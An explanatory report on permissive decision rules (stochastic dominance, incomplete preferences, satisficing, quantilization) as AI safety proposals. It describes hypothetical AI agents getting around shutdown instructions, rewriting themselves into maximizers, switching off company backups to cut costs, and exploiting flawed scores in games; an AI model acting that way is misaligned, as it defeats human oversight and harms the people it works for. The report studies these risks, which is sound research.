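# Permissive decision rules in AI agents: safety feature or specification gap

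## What a permissive decision rule is

A permissive decision rule forbids some of an agent's options and permits the rest, without determining which permitted option the agent takes. Some researchers think such rules make AI agents safer, because the agents don't have to pursue tiny chances of enormous payoffs and have less reason to resist human oversight. Others reply that a permissive rule only lets accidents of training determine the choice, or that any capable agent would end up ranking all its options anyway.

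### Expected utility and stochastic dominance

Both sides compare permissive rules with expected utility maximization, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory applies to prospects, which are options described by their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails is a prospect with a half chance of $2 and a half chance of nothing. Each outcome has a utility, which is a number, and a prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The agent chooses the prospect with the highest expected utility.

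*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) lists four conditions on preferences that together yield expected utility theory. Transitivity requires that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. Completeness, which most permissive rules drop, requires that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

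Expected utility maximization permits more than one option only when options tie exactly for the highest expected utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if getting around a shutdown instruction to finish a task has higher expected utility than obeying it, the theory requires the agent to get around it.

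Stochastic dominance is a far weaker standard. A prospect X stochastically dominates a prospect Y if X gives at least as good a chance as Y of reaching each level of value, and a better chance for at least one level. Formally, P(X ≥ v) ≥ P(Y ≥ v) for every v, and P(X ≥ v) > P(Y ≥ v) for some v.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney illustrates stochastic dominance in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) with two tickets on one toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails, and otherwise they pay nothing. Both are certain to pay at least $0, and both have a 0.5 chance of paying at least $1. But only the Tails ticket can pay at least $2, also with a 0.5 chance. The Tails ticket therefore dominates, even though it pays less than the Heads ticket if the coin lands heads.

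Now suppose an agent must choose between saving ten lives with probability 0.5 and saving one life for certain. The sure option has the better chance of saving at least one life (1 against 0.5), but the gamble has the better chance of saving at least ten (0.5 against 0), so neither dominates. If each life counts equally, the gamble has the higher expected value, five lives against one. But dominance does not take into account how much more ten lives are worth than one, and an agent who thought them worth less than twice as much would favour the sure option.

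Hardly anyone objects to ruling out dominated options. Tarsney observes that the best-known rivals to expected utility theory rule them out too, and the argument for doing so is short. If X dominates Y, one can rearrange which outcomes go with which equally likely states of the world, without changing the probabilities in either prospect, until X does at least as well as Y in every state and better in some. Tarsney defends a much stronger claim, which he concedes is "radically revisionary", that an option is permissible if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it. This rule is permissive because it treats avoiding dominated options as all that rational choice requires. An agent could avoid dominated options and still be required to maximize expected utility among the others.

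A natural objection is that a rule like this permits too much. Taken by itself, it allows an agent to prefer a 51% chance of saving ten lives to a 50% chance of saving a thousand. Tarsney accepts that this looks bad, but argues that dominance settles many more choices once an agent is uncertain how much value the world will contain independently of its choice.

### Missing preferences are not ties

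Dominance leaves the two rescues unranked, which is different from ranking them as equal. Suppose the sure option saves one life and also spares somebody a broken arm. If the two rescues had been equal, that small addition would make the sure option better. Under dominance the rescues remain unranked, because the sure option still offers no chance of saving ten.

Philosophers call the general version of this test the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. But if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. So neither career is better, and they are not equally good either.

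Some philosophers reject the conclusion because they think one career may be better and we don't know which. John Broome and others think the word "better" is vague, so that one of the ordinary relations holds but it is indeterminate which one. These objections are about value, so they have less force against a description of how an agent chooses.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses such a description in *The Shutdown Problem*, a proposal for agents that do not resist being switched off. In his usage, an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. He then applies the same test. Someone choosing between two envelopes, each holding three dollar bills, is indifferent, because adding a bill to either envelope would settle the choice. Someone torn between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown probably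 has what Thornley and Gustafsson both call a preferential gap, because the person would still be torn if the salary for one job rose a little.

Without the test, the distinction between ties and gaps has no practical content. Gustafsson points out that relabelling all the ties of an agent with complete preferences as gaps would not change its exposure to exploitation. Ties and gaps differ in what the agent does after a small improvement to one option.

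Incomparability is also easy to miss in training data. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and Benavoli and colleagues note that raters usually have to pick one. A rater who finds two answers incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes complete preferences would treat this inconsistency as a mistake by the rater.

### What stays open, and what settles it

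The options that a rule does not forbid in a given choice make up the *permissible set*. For agents with incomplete preferences, Gustafsson states the usual rule as follows: an agent may choose a prospect if and only if there is no available prospect that it prefers. The economist Amartya Sen called this maximization and contrasted it with optimization, on which a justified choice has to be at least as good as every alternative. Between two unranked careers, optimization permits neither, and maximization permits both. (Sen's term is awkward here, since an agent can maximize in his sense without maximizing the expectation of anything.)

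Something still has to determine which option in the permissible set the agent takes, and this report calls it the *selection rule*. It may be a coin flip, a habit, a further criterion, or the choice of a person who looks over the set.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Richard Bradley between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require and the choices the agent actually makes. He pictures a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. That doesn't mean it prefers hay, because its preferences equally permitted it to go to the water.

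Petersen and Thornley would give different descriptions of a mule that always goes to the hay out of habit. On Petersen's account, both options can remain permissible, with habit as the selection rule. On Thornley's definition, the mule prefers hay, because it reliably chooses it. In practice, Thornley's behavioural reading is hard to dismiss, because an AI agent whose selection rule never varies acts just like one with a preference, whatever its decision rule permits.

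A *completion* is a full ranking that keeps all of an agent's existing preferences and fills in the missing ones. Suppose the mule is offered a slightly larger bale as a third option. It prefers the larger bale to the smaller but cannot compare either with the water. There are then five completions, because the water can rank above both bales, level with the larger, between the two, level with the smaller, or below both. A completion exists whenever the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. An agent with gaps in otherwise orderly preferences can therefore always be read as having some full ranking, and usually as having any of several.

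### Preferences as a set of utility functions

A single utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory, conceded in 1944 that a person may not always be able to decide between two alternatives. They suggested that representing such a person's preferences would require a utility with several dimensions, but did not develop the idea.

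Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to theirs that does without completeness. It needed a repair two years later, when Aumann reported that one of its theorems was false as stated and gave extra conditions under which it holds. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, then worked out the several-dimensional version in full. In their representation an agent has a set U of utility functions, and

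X is at least as good as Y if and only if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every function u in U.

Dubra and colleagues proved that if the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does, transitive preferences have a representation of this kind exactly when they satisfy independence and a form of continuity. If the preferences are also complete, a single function is enough to represent them, as in the ordinary theory.

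Suppose that, for the two rescues, U contains two functions. One counts every life equally, so the gamble scores 5 and the sure option scores 1. The other values ten lives only 1.5 times as much as one life, so the gamble scores 0.75 and the sure option still scores 1. Because the functions disagree, the agent has no preference. Stochastic dominance is the extreme case in which U contains every function that never assigns less utility to more value, which is why it ranks so few pairs.

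The same representation can be used to construct completions by multiplying each function in U by a positive weight and adding the results. The original preferences don't determine the weights. In the example, an agent that puts more than 1/17 of the weight on counting lives equally will take the gamble, and one that puts less than 1/17 on it will take the sure rescue.

Dubra and colleagues stress that one cannot recover the original incomplete preferences from the single summed function. Maximizing the sum leads to one permissible option, but identifying all of them requires the full set U.

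### The wider family

Openness can come from an agent's beliefs as well as its values. When the evidence does not support one exact probability, some theorists represent belief by a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares this set to a committee whose members each hold one of the opinions. One permissive rule, maximality, forbids an option only if a single other option does better on every probability function in the set. Other rules for such beliefs forbid more options or fewer.

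*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several such rules using an example in which an agent must choose one of six gambles on a coin whose chance of landing heads lies between 28% and 70%.

| Gamble | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Range of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
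| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

If the probability of heads is exact, gamble 2 is best below 2/5, gamble 3 from 2/5 to 2/3, and gamble 1 above 2/3. Without an exact probability, which gambles are permissible depends on the decision rule.

| Rule | Forbids an option when | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | even its highest expected gain is below another option's lowest | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
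| Maximality | one other option has a higher expected gain at every probability | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| E-admissibility | there is no probability at which it is best | 1, 2, 3 |
| Maximin | its lowest expected gain is below another option's lowest | 5 |

At every probability in the range, some other gamble beats gamble 5, but no single gamble beats it across the whole range, so maximality permits it and E-admissibility does not. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe maximin, maximality and E-admissibility as extensions of expected utility theory, since all three coincide with it when the set holds just one probability. When the set holds more than one, maximin behaves quite differently from the other two. Troffaes notes that it usually picks out a single option even for an agent in complete ignorance.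 So vague beliefs alone do not make an agent's rule permissive.

Two other rules are permissive for a different reason. Satisficing permits any option that is good enough. Suppose the agent now knows the coin is fair, so the six gambles have expected gains of 2, 2, 2.5, 1.75, 2.35 and 1.9. A satisficing agent that requires an expected gain of at least 2 may take gamble 1, 2, 3 or 5. A near-best rule permits any option within a fixed margin of the best one. With a margin of 0.2, it permits only gambles 3 and 5.

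AI researchers have turned both ideas into designs for agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes satisficers, which take the first action they find above a threshold, and quantilizers, which pick at random from some top percentage of actions by expected value. Each design therefore specifies how the agent chooses among acceptable actions, by search order in the satisficer and by lottery in the quantilizer. The hope is that an agent that optimizes less hard is less likely to find destructive ways of scoring well. The paper concludes that the loss in performance is too great, because the restraint applies to everything the agent does, including the many tasks where strong optimization is harmless.

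A satisficer can rank all its options and still be free to take one that it ranks below another. The agents that Thornley and Petersen discuss are free to choose among certain options because they don't rank those options against each other. An argument that agents will fill in their missing preferences therefore threatens Thornley's proposal but not satisficing. An argument about who or what chooses among the permitted options applies to both.

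### Three questions about AI agents

Whether permissive rules make AI safer depends first on whether they curb extreme behaviour and preserve oversight. A rule that permits an agent to decline a reckless gamble may also permit it to accept the gamble. Benavoli and colleagues favour incomplete preferences but do not think they are enough for safe shutdown. They would add a ranking in which obeying a shutdown instruction outweighs any amount of success at the task.

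When its rule or instructions leave a choice open, a trained agent rarely chooses at random. It may have a *trained default*, an option it takes in such cases because of how it was trained. Its developers may not have chosen this default and may not even know it exists.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap would last. John Wentworth and David Lorell, whose post *Why Not Subagents* started much of the debate, argue that agents with incomplete preferences will pursue plans that leave them worse off than they needed to be, which would give the agents or their developers a reason to fill in the gaps. Petersen says this is false of agents that plan ahead with a suitable rule, and offers proofs.

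## What such rules do about long-shot gambles

Suppose an agent can either save one life for certain or take a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble's expected value is 1,000 lives, and the sure option's is one. An agent that maximizes expected value must therefore gamble, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

A smaller probability would not change this, as long as the payoff grew to compensate. Philosophers use the word *fanaticism* for preferring a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous payoff to any sure modest good. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) describes a choice between a hundred years of good life for certain and a gamble with a one in 10^100 chance of an even better life and otherwise instant death. Most people would take the hundred years, however good the other life might be. Yet reasoning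 that favors such gambles appears in real debates about priorities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a future civilization could support at least 10^52 human lives. If so, raising the chance of such a future by 10^-30 would be worth at least 10^22 lives in expectation.

### Permission to refuse is also permission to accept

Tarsney's dominance rule forbids only stochastically dominated options. Neither the sure option nor the gamble stochastically dominates the other, so an agent following the rule may choose either.

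Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls a decision theory fanatical when it requires low-probability outcomes to dominate our decisions. By that definition the dominance rule is not fanatical here, because it does not require an agent to take long-shot gambles. An agent could still accept every such gamble without breaking the rule.

The dominance rule can never forbid this gamble in favour of the sure option. As Tarsney notes, when expected values are finite, one option can dominate another only if it has the higher expected value. An agent that always maximizes expected value, even in the most fanatical cases, therefore never violates the dominance rule. If the rule permits both options, the selection rule determines whether the agent takes the gamble.

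### How background uncertainty creates dominance

Tarsney answers the worry that his rule permits too much by appealing to *background uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about how much value there will be regardless of what the agent does. He compares the agent to someone choosing a fund for retirement savings. The saver cares about her total wealth at retirement, which is the value of the fund plus everything else she owns, and she is unsure about both. An agent that cares about the total value in the world is in a similar position but is uncertain about far more.

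Consider a gamble that saves two lives with probability 0.5 and causes one death with probability 0.5, where the alternative is to do nothing. Taken alone, neither option dominates. Now add an unknown amount of background value, measured in lives, and pick any total x. The gamble affects the chance of reaching x in two ways:

- If the background lies between x − 2 and x, winning lifts the total to x or more.
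- If the background lies between x and x + 1, losing drops the total below x.

Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching x if the background is more likely to lie in the lower range than in the upper one. The lower range is twice as wide, so it holds more probability unless the distribution is much denser in the upper range. If the density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives, the gamble improves the chance of reaching every total and therefore dominates doing nothing.

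The condition is hardest to meet at very low totals, where the density increases with x. A normal distribution fails there because, far from its centre, the density changes by larger and larger factors over the same distance. Tarsney therefore assumes heavier tails, which thin out no faster than exponentially. Formally, |β′(x)|/β(x) must have a finite upper limit, where β is the background density. He argues that our uncertainty about the value in the universe meets this condition. Otherwise we would have to be enormously confident that one remote total was more likely than the next, and we have no evidence that could justify this.

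His *sufficiency theorem* generalizes the argument. For options A and B, let Δ(x) be A's chance of gaining at least x minus B's chance. The area where Δ is positive is A's upside, the area where it is negative is A's downside, and the difference between the two areas is A's advantage in expected value. Let r be the largest factor by which the background density changes over a distance no longer than the range of gains and losses at stake. Then

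A dominates B if upside / downside > r.

In the two-life gamble, the upside is 1, the downside is 0.5, and the range is three lives, which again gives the factor of two.

The theorem assumes that gains add to the background, and that the background is independent of both the agent's choice and the gamble's result. Tarsney also assumes exact probabilities and a finite number of possible gains. The heavy tails guarantee that r is finite. Stretching the background distribution brings r down towards 1, so any option with a higher expected value will dominate if the background is stretched far enough.

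A little uncertainty is enough for this to matter. In Tarsney's illustration, the agent is 95% confident that the background lies within 500 lives of its central value. The background follows a Laplace distribution, which falls away exponentially on both sides of a peak. The agent can do nothing, or take a gamble with a 0.5 chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. The gamble has the higher expected value when p is above 0.25 and dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.25226, so the dominance rule and expected value maximization almost coincide here.

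Tarsney then raises the prize from two lives to 2,000. Now the gamble has the higher expected value when p is above 0.00025, but it dominates only when p is above about 0.0030. When p is between those two figures, which differ by a factor of about twelve, the agent may still refuse.

### Why very small probabilities can escape

The *necessity theorem* explains the gap. Applied to a choice between a sure gain and a long shot, it starts from the fact that a long shot with success probability p cannot raise the chance of reaching any total by more than p. But when the long shot fails, the agent has lost the sure gain s, and this matters if the background was just close enough to some total for s to make up the difference. Let m be the highest probability that the background assigns to any range of width s. The long shot can dominate only if

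p > (1 − p) × m.

This condition does not depend on the size of the prize, so if p is too small, no prize is large enough to make the gamble compulsory. Tarsney estimates that the threshold for p is roughly the sure gain divided by the background's interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of its distribution.

So the threshold falls as background uncertainty grows. The same uncertainty that lets the dominance rule settle ordinary choices sensibly also leaves the agent less free to refuse long shots. The figures below assume a sure gain of one life and a Laplace background.

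| Interquartile range of the background, in lives | Chance below which no prize makes the long shot compulsory | One-in-a-million chance of saving a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 720 | optional |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 72,000 | optional |
| 10 million | about 1 in 7.2 million | compulsory |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 720 million | compulsory |

Tarsney thinks the interquartile range for the total value in the universe is at least a billion lives, and perhaps far more, because we don't know how many beings there are or whether their lives are good on average. If he is right, an agent that cares about total value must take the gamble from the start of this section. It is free to decline only gambles with a much smaller chance of success.

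The dominance rule constrains an agent less when its concerns are narrower. Tarsney accepts that someone who cares only about her own village faces less background uncertainty, though he expects it to still be large compared with the stakes of most everyday choices. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that cared only about the result of its current task could refuse more long shots than one that cared about the whole world, but the rule would also give it less guidance about ordinary risks.

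In Bostrom's thought experiment *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use superhuman powers to give you an enormous reward. If you are sceptical, he promises more. Unless your confidence in him falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, expected value maximization eventually requires you to hand over the wallet. The dominance rule doesn't require this once your confidence is below the threshold, however much he promises. Tarsney concludes that an agent following the rule is significantly more resistant to this kind of manipulation.

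But the threshold can be extremely low. Suppose the money in the wallet could do a hundredth as much good as saving a life, and the background has an interquartile range of a billion lives. The threshold is then about one in a hundred billion. If an agent thinks the probability that the mugger will keep his promise is higher than that, it must pay when the promise is large enough. Below the threshold, it is still permitted to pay.

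Some may worry that the rule now demands too many gambles that look fanatical. Tarsney replies that the case for avoiding dominated options is far stronger than our intuitions about such gambles, so we would have a good argument for taking them. That is a reasonable defence of dominance as a theory of rationality, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted the rule to keep agents away from long shots.

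### Why not forbid long shots?

A stricter rule could require agents to refuse long-shot gambles. Tarsney calls this position *anti-fanaticism* and argues in his 2023 paper that it cannot be right in every case.

He begins by widening the range of cases, because real long shots seldom offer a tiny chance of something otherwise impossible. For example, a candidate already has some chance of winning before you vote, and your vote raises it slightly. The choice is between a small improvement that you get whatever else happens and a small shift of probability from a worse outcome to a far better one. General anti-fanaticism holds that there is some improvement and some small probability for which an agent must always prefer the sure improvement to a shift of that size or less, however good the better outcome is and however likely it already was.

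Tarsney proves that this conflicts with three principles:

- Acyclicity: if an agent prefers each prospect in a series to the next, it does not prefer the last to the first.
- Minimal dominance: if one outcome is better than another, the agent must prefer the better one for certain to the worse one for certain.
- No best outcome: for every outcome, there is a strictly better outcome.

A parallel proof covers tiny risks of terrible outcomes. It replaces the last principle with "no worst outcome", meaning that for every outcome there is a strictly worse one. Neither proof requires value to be unbounded, since the differences between successively better or worse outcomes could keep shrinking.

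As a small example of how the proof works, suppose an agent must always prefer one sure improvement, say an extra year of happy life, to any probability shift of up to one third. There are three equally likely states, and the numbers count improvements over some starting outcome.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
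| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

P0 and P1 both improve on a baseline of 0 in state 1 and 4 in the other two states. Adding one improvement in every state gives P1, and shifting a third of the probability from 0 to 4 gives P0. Anti-fanaticism therefore requires the agent to prefer P1 to P0, and the same reasoning requires it to prefer P2 to P1 and P3 to P2. But P0 is 4 for certain and P3 is 3 for certain, so minimal dominance requires it to prefer P0 to P3, which completes a cycle. For a realistic threshold such as one in a million, the argument needs a million states and a million steps, and the principle of no best outcome guarantees that the improvements never run out.

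Tarsney thinks acyclicity is the only one of the three that anyone could plausibly give up. An agent that ignored only probability differences below 10^-15 would have no cycle shorter than 10^15 steps, so it would be hard to exploit. He still thinks giving up acyclicity would be too great a loss.

Two well-known remedies for fanaticism avoid cycles, but neither prevents fanaticism in all cases. The first puts an upper limit on utility, which makes an agent refuse many simple long shots. But if the future is already likely to be very good, one more sure improvement adds almost no utility, and the agent may prefer a minute reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life. The second ignores the best and worst 0.01%, say, of each prospect's outcomes. This doesn't affect a choice about lowering an extinction risk from 50% to very slightly less, because that change falls in the middle of the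 distribution.

### Whether the argument catches a permissive rule

The proof works only if the agent prefers the sure improvement at every step. An agent that lacks some of these preferences has no cycle, even if it often takes the sure improvement. Tarsney therefore recommends incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. They must be incomplete because an agent with complete and transitive preferences would have to prefer at least one prospect in the table to the one below it, and so would sometimes favour a small shift in probability over a sure improvement.

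The argument does count against another permissive view, which lets each agent choose between fully fanatical and fully anti-fanatical preferences. An agent that chose fully anti-fanatical preferences would have to violate one of the three principles. A defensible rule can therefore let an agent refuse particular long shots, but not prefer the sure improvement in every case.

Even a rule that survives the argument can leave an agent worse off over a series of choices. Setting background uncertainty aside, dominance permits every step from P0 to P3. An agent that forgot its earlier choices could take all three steps and end up with 3 for certain when it could have had 4. Tarsney proposes that the agent treat each choice as a new preference. Once it has chosen P1 over P0 and P2 over P1, it ranks P2 at least as high as P0. It already prefers P0 to P3, so it stops at P2. In the version with a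 million states, this agent could take the sure improvement 999,999 times before it had to stop.

### Objections to dominance as the whole of rational choice

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to replace expected value with dominance, but would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. In his example, one gamble pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8 and so on, and another pays double those amounts with the same probabilities. Both have infinite expected value, so expected value cannot rank them, but the second gamble dominates the first. Using dominance only as a backup would leave fanaticism in place wherever expected values are finite. Sempere's criticism also does not address background uncertainty, which is Tarsney's main answer to the objection that dominance leaves too many choices undecided.

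That answer oddly implies that whether an agent must take a risk to save lives here can depend on its uncertainty about beings in distant galaxies whom it will never affect. Tarsney defends this with the case of Methuselah, the only sentient being ever to exist, who makes a single choice between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, typically in the thousands. Methuselah can no longer guarantee himself 100 good years by declining the gamble, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any total he might care about. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about distant galaxies works the same way. The analogy is convincing for an agent that cares about the overall total, but an agent that cares only about the difference it makes has no reason to add the box's number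 to its own result.

Zhao objects from the opposite direction in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that all but the most risk-averse agents, when considering a long series of decisions, would prefer that we consistently maximize expected value. If so, an agent that uses its freedom to refuse good gambles is following a policy that few people would choose. The argument is strong for ordinary risks, which tend to even out over many decisions, but weaker for long shots. An agent that took a one-in-a-million gamble a thousand times would still have a 99.9% chance of winning nothing, and it would need almost 700,000 attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one win.

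Some philosophers also deny that agents must always avoid dominated options, especially when outcomes are incomparable. Suppose a coin toss will decide between a career in law and a career in music, which the agent cannot rank. Under the first option, heads means law and tails means music. Under the second, heads means music and tails means law, and either career pays slightly more. However the coin lands, the second option's result is not better than the first's, because a small raise doesn't make the two careers comparable. But the second option gives the same chances of the same careers with better pay, so it dominates the first. Bales and colleagues hold that an agent may still choose the first option, as does Schoenfield. Tarsney replies that they pair the outcomes arbitrarily, and that the second option would be better every time if we compared law with better-paid law and music with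 better-paid music.

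## What decides when the rule does not

Tarsney's dominance rule leaves an agent free to accept or refuse many long shots, but the agent still has to do one or the other. Under any permissive rule, a second rule, the selection rule, has to pick among the permitted options. Together, the two rules determine what the agent does in every situation, or the probability of each action if the selection rule is a lottery.

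Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its cloud computing bill by at least 10% without saying how, and four plans would meet that target.

| Plan | Saving | Chance that one of the company's engineers would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete unused files | 12% | 60% |
| Renegotiate the contract | 15% | 30% |
| Move to cheaper servers | 25% | 9.9% |
| Switch off the backups | 40% | 0.1% |

The instruction permits all four plans, including the one that could ruin the company. Someone who knows only the instruction therefore can't promise anything better than the worst plan. If P is the permissible set and h(a) is the harm option a would do, the rule alone guarantees only that the harm will be at most the largest h(a) in P.

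Any better guarantee has to come from the selection rule, and developers can rely on it only if they know that rule and have checked it. The *specification-gap argument* is that a permissive rule leaves part of the agent's behaviour unspecified, and the dangerous behaviour may be in that part.

Permissive rules are still useful, although the argument is right about guarantees. Forbidding options has value by itself. If the company also forbade plans that put data at risk, the backups would be safe under any selection rule. Some selection rules, such as letting a person choose the plan, are available only to an agent with a permissive rule. An agent that had to maximize savings would have to switch off the backups and could not let a person choose a different plan.

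### Five selection rules

The simplest selection rule is to keep to the current course unless the decision rule forbids it. If the company is already renegotiating its contract, the agent continues with that. This also prevents the slide from a sure 4 to a sure 3 in Tarsney's example. But the agent will stay on a poor course if the decision rule permits it, and a new task may not have a current course.

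Picking evenly at random among the four plans limits the chance of the worst one, switching off the backups, to 25%. But if the agent faces the same choice ten times, the chance that it switches off the backups at least once is 94%. The odds also depend on what counts as a separate plan. If the company has three data centres and the agent lists switching off each one's backups as a separate plan, the chance of a harmful choice rises from 25% to 50%.

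A second criterion can narrow the choice. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) studies agents that aim for expected results within a target range, then use performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of achieving them. In the cloud example, the agent could pick the plan that is easiest to undo. This protects against irreversible harm if the agent measures reversibility correctly, but not against harms that the criterion leaves out. If the criterion ranks every plan, the agent is maximizing again, though only within the permissible set.

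A trained default makes an agent more predictable, but only to someone who has observed its behavior. Developers can test what their models do when instructions leave a choice open. If an agent moved to cheaper servers in every test, it will probably do so again in a similar case.

The agent can also ask a person to choose, and researchers have designed algorithms for this. Deferring to a person is safe only if that person understands what each plan would do.

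### "Good enough" still permits maximizing

A satisficer accepts any option above a threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argues that it can still have a reason to go to extremes. If a satisficer's target is an expected nine paperclips and it can rewrite its own code, it can reach that target by turning itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer can expect at least as many paperclips as a satisficer. This may also be easier than working out a complicated plan.

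A reader of the post gave the example of Sally the Satisficer, who is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would turn down the nine to get ten, so its expected total is nine. Sally can therefore meet her target by becoming a maximizer.

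If Sally chose a whole strategy before the coin toss, she could plan to turn down the nine and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong accepts this, but replies that she would then already be behaving like a maximizer.

Another reader proposed counting no more than nine paperclips in any outcome. Without the cap, a satisficer may accept gambles that permissive rules were meant to avoid. A 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten, which satisfies an agent with a target of nine. With the cap, the gamble is almost worthless. But the capped agent is an expected utility maximizer with a limit on its utility, and Armstrong notes that it might count its paperclips obsessively to make sure it has enough.

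Armstrong later decided that the main problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined, rather than that they would want to maximize. Suppose an agent can meet its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. Its rule allows it to press the button and stop, or to turn itself into a maximizer of almost anything first, as long as the button still gets pressed. Nothing in the rule defines the minimum necessary or requires the agent to stop there, although we imagine that a satisficer will.

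### Quantilizers and their bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selection rule with a numerical guarantee. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

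Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make the new total 1. An action on the cutoff may be only partly included, and anything below the cutoff gets zero. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be a cost that the designers left out of the utility function, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

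expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q.

If the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that chance is one in a million under the base distribution, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer's chance of causing a catastrophe is then at most 100 times as high, or one in ten thousand. It reaches that figure only if every catastrophic action is in the top 1%. The designers don't have to know which actions are catastrophic, only that the base distribution rarely produces them.

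In the cloud example, the engineers' choices can serve as the base distribution.

| Selection rule | Chance of switching off the backups | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the engineers (q = 1) | 0.1% | 14.2% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1% | 25.2% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 10% | 26.5% |
| Even lottery over the four plans | 25% | 23% |
| Maximize savings | 100% | 40% |

With q at 0.1, the agent nearly always moves to cheaper servers, which carries a 1% risk and saves much more than imitation. Lowering q to 0.01 multiplies the risk by ten but adds little more than one percentage point to the saving.

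A quantilizer, like a satisficer, could in principle build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI argues that this is unlikely if such delegation would be bizarre under the base distribution. Whether it would be depends on whose behaviour the distribution reflects. If it reflects engineers who regularly hand whole projects to AI agents, delegation would not be bizarre.

The bound also weakens over a series of choices, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a catastrophe requires three unusual steps in a row, and a person takes each step 1% of the time, independently of the others. The person has a one in a million chance of causing the catastrophe. If those steps have the highest expected utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses one step at a time is certain to take all three. It has to choose among whole plans to keep the bound at one in ten thousand.

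*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the effects missing from the utility function could be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good. If they could also be arbitrarily good, only exact imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer takes some actions less often than a person would, and those might be the ones with enormous hidden benefits. If the hidden harm is limited but the hidden benefit is not, either maximizing or imitating gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

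Carey also tested the idea in three simple games, using recordings of people playing them. In each game, the agents received a flawed measure of success. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximizing agents exploited the flaws in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the true measure. But only one quantilizer, in a game about a hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse. *when to use quantilization*, a post that restates Taylor's results, concludes that it is still unclear whether her assumptions fit important real tasks.

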